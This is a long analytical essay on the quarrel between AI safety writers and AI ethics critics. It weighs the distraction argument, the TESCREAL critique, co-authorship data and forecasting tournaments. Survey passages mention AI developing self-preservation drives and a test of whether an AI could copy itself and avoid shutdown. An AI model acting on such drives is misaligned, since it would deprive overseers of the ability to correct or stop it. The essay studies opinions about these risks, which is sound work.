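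Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, had organised Google employees against a contract for military drone software before she left the company in 2019. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said it was "stunning" that someone would say that present harms, which fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, "aren't existential". Hinton used the word for dangers to the existence of humanity. Whittaker used it for dangers to the existence of particular people, which can include a wrongful arrest. Her objection therefore missed his point, though his phrase "existentially serious" was vague enough to be read her way.

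She then offered a motive. She took the remark to mean that present harms do not threaten Hinton, who has millions of dollars and shares in AI companies, whereas a superintelligent machine would mean that "men like me" were no longer the most powerful. She marked this as her own interpretation and gave no evidence for it.

It was fair to raise his interests, because he had given Tapper's viewers very little argument and they had to rely on his reputation. But a conflict of interest undermines what he said only if it gave him a reason to say it. Owning shares in AI companies is a reason to keep quiet about the danger, unless frightening talk raises the share price by making the products look powerful. Whittaker did not argue in the interview that it does.

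She also complained that Hinton had not supported Google's critics when the company punished them. Margaret Mitchell made the same complaint to Fortune (2023). Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had no dealings with Gebru at Google, and that he decided not to comment because colleagues he trusted disagreed about her dismissal. His silence in 2020 has no bearing on whether AI could take over, even if readers find his explanation weak.

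When Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by his ranking, he said that the replacement of humans by digital intelligence was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but that these were happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". The article describes him as "more concerned about his hypothetical than the present reality". This summary keeps his ranking but omits his call for urgent action, so the objection that he wants to leave discrimination for later applies to the summary but not to his statement.

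The same article quotes a broader claim about motives from Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company. She said that "Doomer" types are mostly wealthy enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so they think the biggest problem is whether AI can set off a nuclear weapon. This may well explain why some people notice one danger before another, and it would be a good reason to put people with different experiences on a committee that decides which risks to study. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, since money doesn't protect anyone from extinction.

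### Aaronson on two communities

Scott Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* comes closer to explaining critics by their motives. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, gave the lecture in November 2022, during a year working on AI safety at OpenAI. He told the students that AI ethics and AI alignment are "two communities that despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

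He first attributed the hostility to the two sides' beliefs. He warned that he was radically oversimplifying, and said that ethics people worry mainly about current AIs "being racist or things like that" and about companies misusing AI to get richer, while alignment people think a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. Each side might therefore feel that the other was missing the point. He added that ethics people are almost all on the political left and alignment people are often centrists or libertarians, which "surely feeds into it as well".

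Aaronson cited politics as an additional cause of the quarrel and applied this explanation to both sides, but he did not say that the ethics researchers were wrong about bias because they were on the left. He wanted a field that covered "the entire spectrum of worries", from existing systems to speculative future ones. He also warned his own side that a field without experiments or rigorous mathematics risks "cult-like dynamics", in which its leaders decide which problems are important. He gave no figures for anybody's politics, so his listeners had only his impression.

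Aaronson's description of AI ethics leaves out emissions, surveillance and working conditions, and the phrase "or things like that" makes racism sound like a minor software fault. A listener could conclude that better content filters would satisfy the critics, but they would not satisfy Gebru and her co-authors. Aaronson did not use this description to argue against the ethics researchers, though, so it is an incomplete summary and not a straw man.

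Neither Hinton nor Aaronson attributes the critics' views to rivalry for funding, professional disappointment or wishful thinking. Bender has rejected the suggestion that her criticism is sour grapes, but she was mostly answering people on social media. A charge that safety writers habitually dismiss their critics in these ways would need evidence from named texts, and Hinton's and Aaronson's do not provide it.

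### Two forms of the distraction argument

Critics of safety writers often argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Nature editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such statements can mean at least two things.

The empirical version of the argument is that people who read that AI may kill everyone will worry less about biased hiring software. The political version is that extinction talk helps companies attract investment and present themselves as the experts governments must consult, while regulators turn from existing products to hypothetical ones. Fortune reported the political worry in May 2023, writing that some people feared hype about superhuman machines was hindering practical safeguards on largely unregulated products.

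Both forms of the argument are about effects. Saying that companies or safety writers talk about extinction *in order to* distract the public adds a claim about motive. Extinction talk could distract people and still be justified, just as news of a war may distract from a housing shortage. The argument is therefore about priorities and does not rebut the case that AI could cause a catastrophe.

Whittaker combined the two forms. She made a claim about attention when she told Fast Company that people who talk to chatbots fall into "a kind of trance" that distracts them from what is real. Above all, she said, it distracts them from the fact that a handful of corporations control the technology and will decide what it does and whom it serves. Hinton's CNN interview gives her some support. Asked whether technology companies would be part of the solution, he called them the people "most likely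 to be able to see how to keep this under control". He had just agreed with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak that some regulation was probably needed, but said he was no expert on what it should look like.

### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the empirical form of the distraction claim. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with short lead texts. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT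 rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

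The rise in the third study was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects existed, about three or four tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. They therefore reported adjusted P values as well.

One result did favour the distraction hypothesis. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. The third study was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its estimate was a rise of 0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.40. The third study is therefore compatible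 with a small drop in concern, but not with one as large as 0.42.

Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that fears about alarmist coverage may be exaggerated.

This is good evidence against the empirical form, at least for a single exposure to headlines, but weaker evidence about years of coverage. An editor with space for one story about AI may also print the one about extinction and drop the one about hiring software, and an experiment that gives every reader five headlines cannot detect that. The experiment did not test the political form, because survey ratings do not measure which companies gained investment or what legislators chose to discuss. Hoes and Gilardi mention the complaint that extinction talk suits technology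 companies, but their title, taken alone, seems to refute that complaint too. Hoes stated the finding more narrowly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Which form safety writers answer

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* responds to "the common claim" that existential risks distract from immediate harms. It reports that Hoes checked, "and the claim simply is not true". That is a fair reply to anyone who says that reading about existential risks makes people stop caring about bias. But Whittaker's main complaint is about corporate control, and she could accept all the experimental results and still hold it. Readers who take "the common claim" to include her complaint will think the experiments refuted it, although they did not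 test it.

The same post also makes a legitimate claim about motive. When Hoes announced her result on social media, she contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom". The post calls the phrase obnoxious and infers that any bias she had was against people who worry about extinction, which makes a finding in their favour more believable. It adds that "the finding remains the finding", whatever she thinks of those people.

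*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave out documented harms.

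*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers the political form by examining the effects that extinction talk supposedly has: more hype and investment, more prominence for AI companies, and a framing of the debate that suits them. For each effect, it asks whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would draw attention from present harms. It suggests that critics have the order wrong on investment, because ChatGPT brought in the money and the rush to build more systems then increased the fear of extinction. It also points out that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms, since these can damage their brands.

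These doubts are reasonable, but they do not show that the political form is false. Even if ChatGPT started the boom, extinction talk could still have affected how governments responded to it. The question is hard to settle by anecdote. Fortune's article, for example, also reported that European lawmakers were speeding up their work on sweeping AI rules in the same weeks that Hinton was on television. A proper test would compare legislators' agendas, research budgets or enforcement before and after the warnings, and allow for everything else that changed.

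### The TESCREAL paper

Critics also explain safety writers by their motives, on a larger scale than anything in Aaronson's lecture. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal First Monday about what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these movements variously hope to enhance human beings, settle space, create minds unlike ours, reason better or do the most good, and some expect a superhuman intelligence soon.

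DAIR's web page for *The TESCREAL Bundle* says the paper explains how AGI became a dominant goal and what motivates people to build it. In *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists*, Stephen Downes quotes a summary that says all seven belief systems in the bundle descend from the "first-wave Anglo-American eugenics tradition", the early movement that aimed to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces both AI "boosters" and "doomers" to the bundle.

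Gebru and Torres ask why people want to build AGI, and that question can only be answered with motives and history, so both are relevant. But the eugenic lineage they trace should not be used to reject an argument about AI risk. Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher, who developed much of the statistics that Hoes and Gilardi rely on, were eugenicists, and that is no reason to distrust the headline experiments. If a safety writer's argument still depends on a eugenic premise, a critic can quote the premise and attack it without mentioning its ancestry.

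Whether the lineage is correct is a separate question. *Against TESCREALISM* denies it for effective altruism, which it traces to the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. That is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because founders can adopt older ideas without knowing where they came from. The blogger also admits to not knowing what roughly half of the seven movements are, which weakens the denial that they are related.

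### Brennan's reply

The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (Asterisk, 2024). Brennan concedes that the concept can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both believe that human minds are not special and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, and says a medieval peasant would be more struck by the two parties' shared belief in elections than by their disagreements.

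Brennan mainly objects that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the assumptions behind their conversations, and treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. This charge of misrepresentation is stronger against some of Torres's writing than against the paper. A note by Globaia on the paper says that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all the views described, and that many people who work on AI are unaware of them. Torres has also accepted distinctions in conversation, replying "That sounds right to me" when a former editor of the transhumanist magazine h+ told Mindplex that hardly anybody in that world around 2010 talked of sacrificing the living to imaginary future people.

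Brennan says in a footnote that the essay will mostly discuss Torres, who has written far more on the subject than Gebru. That is open and reasonable, but the essay never addresses the claim about eugenics in the paper's title, so a reader who knows the dispute only from Brennan would not learn that the claim exists.

Torres is quoted at enough length for readers to check one of their summaries of longtermism. Torres writes that, for longtermists, the worst thing about an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of people who would never be born, so we should do "everything we can" to ensure that they exist, even at the cost of harming people alive now, "or so this line of reasoning straightforwardly implies". The last clause marks the conclusion as an inference, which is weak if longtermism means, as Brennan defines it, that effects on the far future are *one* of the most important considerations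 in ethics. Brennan adds that large funders divide their money between present and future people, and that longtermist philosophers generally treat arguments for killing people to reduce existential risk by a tiny amount as paradoxes to solve.

Brennan is less careful when summarizing Torres. Brennan cites a passage in which Torres recommends that we "slow down or completely halt" technological innovation, and another article that calls for an end to economic growth. Brennan first allows that Torres may have overstated their view, then works out what would follow if they meant it, including the deaths of premature babies who need ventilators. By the end, Brennan has dropped both this caveat and the words "slow down", and attributes Torres's critique to "a complete rejection of technological progress". The objection about the babies succeeds against a complete rejection, but not against somebody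 who would accept a slower pace.

That conclusion is also a claim about motive, since it attributes Torres's criticism of the seven movements to a dislike of technology. It doesn't fit Brennan's own account of the dispute. Earlier in the essay, Brennan says the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who thinks AI may kill us within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change. Later, Brennan says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like.

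Brennan also calls the subject "a personal issue for Torres", who used to be a longtermist. A former member may hold a grudge but may also know the movement better than an outsider, so the remark is little evidence of whether Torres is right. Brennan makes a more serious accusation by saying it is "convenient" for Torres to "pretend" that longtermists accept the paradoxes, because pretending implies that Torres knows they don't. Brennan's evidence, that philosophers have published attempts to escape the paradoxes, shows at most that Torres is mistaken.

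## Whether misreported critics deepen the divide

A critic can correct a single misreading in a reply. Repeated misreadings could also have a cumulative effect and make safety writers and their critics less willing to read each other. With Lund's account of Vega as the example, the process would go like this:

1. Lund writes that, in Vega's view, machines will never translate as well as people. Most of his readers never open her article, so they believe him.
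2. Vega sees what he wrote, decides that answering people who haven't read her is a waste of time, and stops replying.
3. Lund's readers notice her silence and conclude that she has no answer.
4. Lund's readers come to know court researchers mainly through the columnist who thinks that machines have no souls, and Vega's colleagues come to know safety writers mainly through Lund's worst sentences. Each group reads less of the other's work, so fewer readers can spot the next bad summary.

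Some people rely on summaries even when they write rebuttals. One safety writer acknowledged basing a reply to LeCun on a forum comment about his arguments.

Critics who stopped replying are harder to find. Marcus kept answering Alexander, and Bender was still explaining "stochastic parrots" five years after the paper. She and her co-authors broke publicly with the pause letter within days. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest when they declined to answer the AI Futures Project point by point, but they published a guide to their view instead and later signed a joint statement with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. These critics all have large audiences, however. A less prominent researcher could give up unnoticed, and a search through published disputes would not find that person.

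Some people do describe the other side at its worst. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the Nature editorial about AI doomsday talk dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's trick that draws attention away from the real issues. *Big bang, low bar* objects that the warnings come from leading scientists such as Stuart Russell. A reader who knew the warnings only from the editorial would have little reason to read Russell. But one editorial cannot show how often this happens or whether it changes what readers think.

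An experiment could test the effect on readers. Researchers could give some people Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor as he wrote it, and others a version that corrects the sentence about people's willingness to use AI. They could then ask both groups what they think of Narayanan and Kapoor and whether they want to read their essay. The studies below are less direct, measuring who works with whom, what experts know about safety arguments, and what researchers think other people believe.

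### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and had a language model discard papers that matched a keyword but were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

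They gave each paper a score:

s = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords).

A paper scoring 1 counts as pure safety and one scoring 0 as pure ethics. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics, and under 10% mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors the same way from their papers, then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same field. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration across the fields lowers each field's share but counts only once in the total. The three figures are consistent with about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 across the fields.

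Chance does not explain this separation. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

The method creates some of the separation. Authors' labels come from the same papers that connect them, so two people who have only published together must get the same label. Shuffling the labels removes this link and therefore cannot show how much of the 83.1% the link accounts for. People also usually write papers with colleagues who study the same subject, so two branches of computer science with no dispute between them might well produce similar figures.

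Other results suggest that the fields are less isolated than the headline figure implies. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people writing papers with very many others.

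Co-authorship is also a poor measure of whether people read each other, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Byrnes summarized Pope and Belrose quite fairly without being their co-author. People who want to unite the fields can also misreport one of them. Roytburg and Miller cite "broad support for the 2023 research moratorium" as evidence that the two communities share a criticism of AI development. In the same sentence, they mention DAIR, which published the parrot authors' objections to the letter proposing that moratorium. DAIR's researchers criticize the AI industry, but the letter is a bad example of common ground.

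### How well experts know the safety arguments

Safety writers sometimes explain disagreement by saying that their critics don't know the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and those with strong opinions about AI risk may have been more likely to reply.

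Field asked the experts how well they knew certain terms. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival. Another 21% knew that term well or fairly well, and the rest knew it a little. In the abstract, however, he writes that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which makes the experts look more ignorant than they were.

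Only 37% of the participants claimed to know even a little about instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some of them must have agreed with much of the idea without recognising the term.

The participants who knew the terms best tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AIs more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

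This may be true of some people, but his data do not show it. Anyone who worries about AI catastrophe has a reason to learn the vocabulary, so the worry may have come first. The connection is also weak in places. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in the other.

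Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts: a discussion of alignment by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached the final questions. Still, the experiment does not support the hope that sceptics will be persuaded once they read the arguments.

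The critics whom safety writers answer most often are even less likely to disagree because they don't know the arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor had read enough to argue in detail against nonproliferation and superintelligence, and Pope quoted Yudkowsky's list of lethal problems item by item.

Field's survey also gives a reason not to describe doubters as people who deny the danger. Among participants, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have held both views.

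### What researchers think other people believe

The best figures on researchers' mistaken beliefs about their colleagues predate ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements, and to predict how many of their colleagues would agree. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* is based on the answers of 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field.

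| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important language problem | 47% | 17% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 49% | 51% |
| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 47% | 36% |

The first row contains the largest error in the survey. In 2022 these researchers thought that almost half of their colleagues believed in scale alone, but only about one in six did. By Caplan's rule, which compares how common a critic says a view is with how common it really is, somebody who attacked the belief in scale as the field's ordinary opinion would have overstated its popularity almost threefold. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models did not reflect what most researchers thought. Respondents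 who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average, by a small margin.

The researchers did, however, correctly predict that their colleagues were split on whether a language model could understand language, the central question in the parrot dispute. Public controversy can therefore make people notice a disagreement as well as exaggerate one side of it.

The survey is limited evidence about the camps. Michael and colleagues reached only about 5% of the researchers they targeted. More than half of the respondents were in the United States, and many had heard of the survey on Twitter. They were predicting the views of their own field rather than those of an opposing camp. The proportions have probably changed since 2022, because the models have improved so much.

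A forecasting tournament offers evidence closer to the dispute about catastrophe. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe how specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

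The worried participants overestimated how much other people agreed with them. The four-step process predicts a different mistake, in which participants have an exaggerated picture of the sceptics and so guess that the sceptics' forecasts are lower than they really are. The worried participants' mistake could still lead to bad summaries, since a writer who thinks that most informed people share his fear may assume that anyone who doesn't is uninformed.

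### Other explanations for the divide

The camps may be divided for reasons that have little to do with how they describe each other, including money. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) recounts how Open Philanthropy, a large funder, made AI safety a priority. Its staff held informal discussions with researchers and investors who had already warned about AI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had been influenced by Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and by an earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute. He concluded that no mainstream academic field was the place to find expertise on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about them than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.

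A funder who believes this has little reason to give the money to existing departments that study technology and society. AI safety could therefore develop separate jobs and networks even if everyone summarized each other perfectly. Karnofsky reached his conclusion several years before "Stochastic Parrots" came out, so the quarrels over that paper can't have caused this part of the separation, though they may have made it worse.

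Institutions can also keep the camps apart. Roytburg and Miller point to separate conferences, funding and academic departments, and even conferences that invite both kinds of research tend to put them in separate tracks. They also suggest, without testing the idea, that the division reflects a deeper disagreement, in which safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

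Different priorities would divide people even if every misreading were corrected. Someone who thinks society should first help the people AI is already harming could report Hinton's view accurately and still object to how he ranks the dangers.

The two sides' politics are harder to assess, because Aaronson gave only his impression of them. The 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues complicates Chowdhury's claim that "Doomer" types are mostly people whose wealth, race or sex protects them from inequality. In that survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The share was 46% among women and 53% among members of underrepresented minorities. These respondents were not necessarily "Doomers", and Michael and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking of the harm technology already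 does to such groups. But their answers show that people can worry about both present harms and catastrophe.

None of these studies shows that bad summaries caused the split or measures how much they added to it. If bad summaries were the main cause, people who learned to describe each other's views accurately should end up closer together.

### Eight weeks of trying to understand each other

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tried this in April and May 2023. That July, in *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that the sides had failed to converge in the tournament because many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. The institute had already finished its follow-up project, but the results bear on his idea.

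Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, most of whom Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended. The participants debated in writing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The skeptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned participants 31.

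The concerned participants and the skeptics learned to summarize each other's views quite well. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everybody and distrusted long theoretical arguments with little evidence behind them. The skeptics knew that the concerned participants saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and expected competition to make companies careless.

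One difference that remained was that the skeptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to list, as one of the best arguments for concern, that people should be very careful about terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely. But the concerned participants' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was 25% at the start, so most of them did not think it was so unlikely. A writer who presented this argument as the concerned participants' main one would have made a weak man of their case.

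The summaries did not bring the estimates together. Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Arguments made during the project therefore explain only part of this small change.

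The skeptics' lack of movement was not necessarily stubbornness. Let U be a catastrophe caused by AI, and let C be any discovery that would raise a skeptic's estimate of U to at least 1%. Then

P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U | C),

so a skeptic who puts P(U) at 0.1% cannot consistently give C a probability above 0.001/0.01, or 10%. Such a person should expect to see nothing very alarming most of the time. Even the best question that the participants found about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%. It asked whether testers would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down.

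The participants agreed about more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by then, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A safety writer would have been wrong to describe the skeptics as unconcerned or as doubting that powerful AI would ever arrive.

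The remaining disagreement was partly about how the world works. The skeptics assumed that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants reasoned from the many species that died out after more intelligent humans arrived. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers no easy way to choose between such groups, because superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions from the original tournament that had been settled by mid-2025.

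Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement probably did not come mainly from a failure to understand the arguments. This is reasonable, but they judged the quality of the summaries themselves and did not directly ask participants whether the other group had understood them. Some participants volunteered that it had not. Three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group, and one of the eleven skeptics was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

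The project is weaker evidence about hostility between the camps than about their disagreement. The institute chose people who seemed willing to cooperate, and paid them. Moderators stepped in when the written debate became combative. The participants argued about the probability of a catastrophe, not about whether bias or extinction deserves attention first, so the result may not apply to the quarrel between safety writers and AI ethics critics.

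The project also can't show whether moderated conversation works better than written rebuttals. Moderators attended most of the roughly 35 video calls, but every participant also wrote on the forum, and no group only wrote. The joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* writers has the same limitation, because it came out of a two-day workshop followed by several rounds of written revision. In both cases, people described their opponents more accurately after they had to show those opponents the description.
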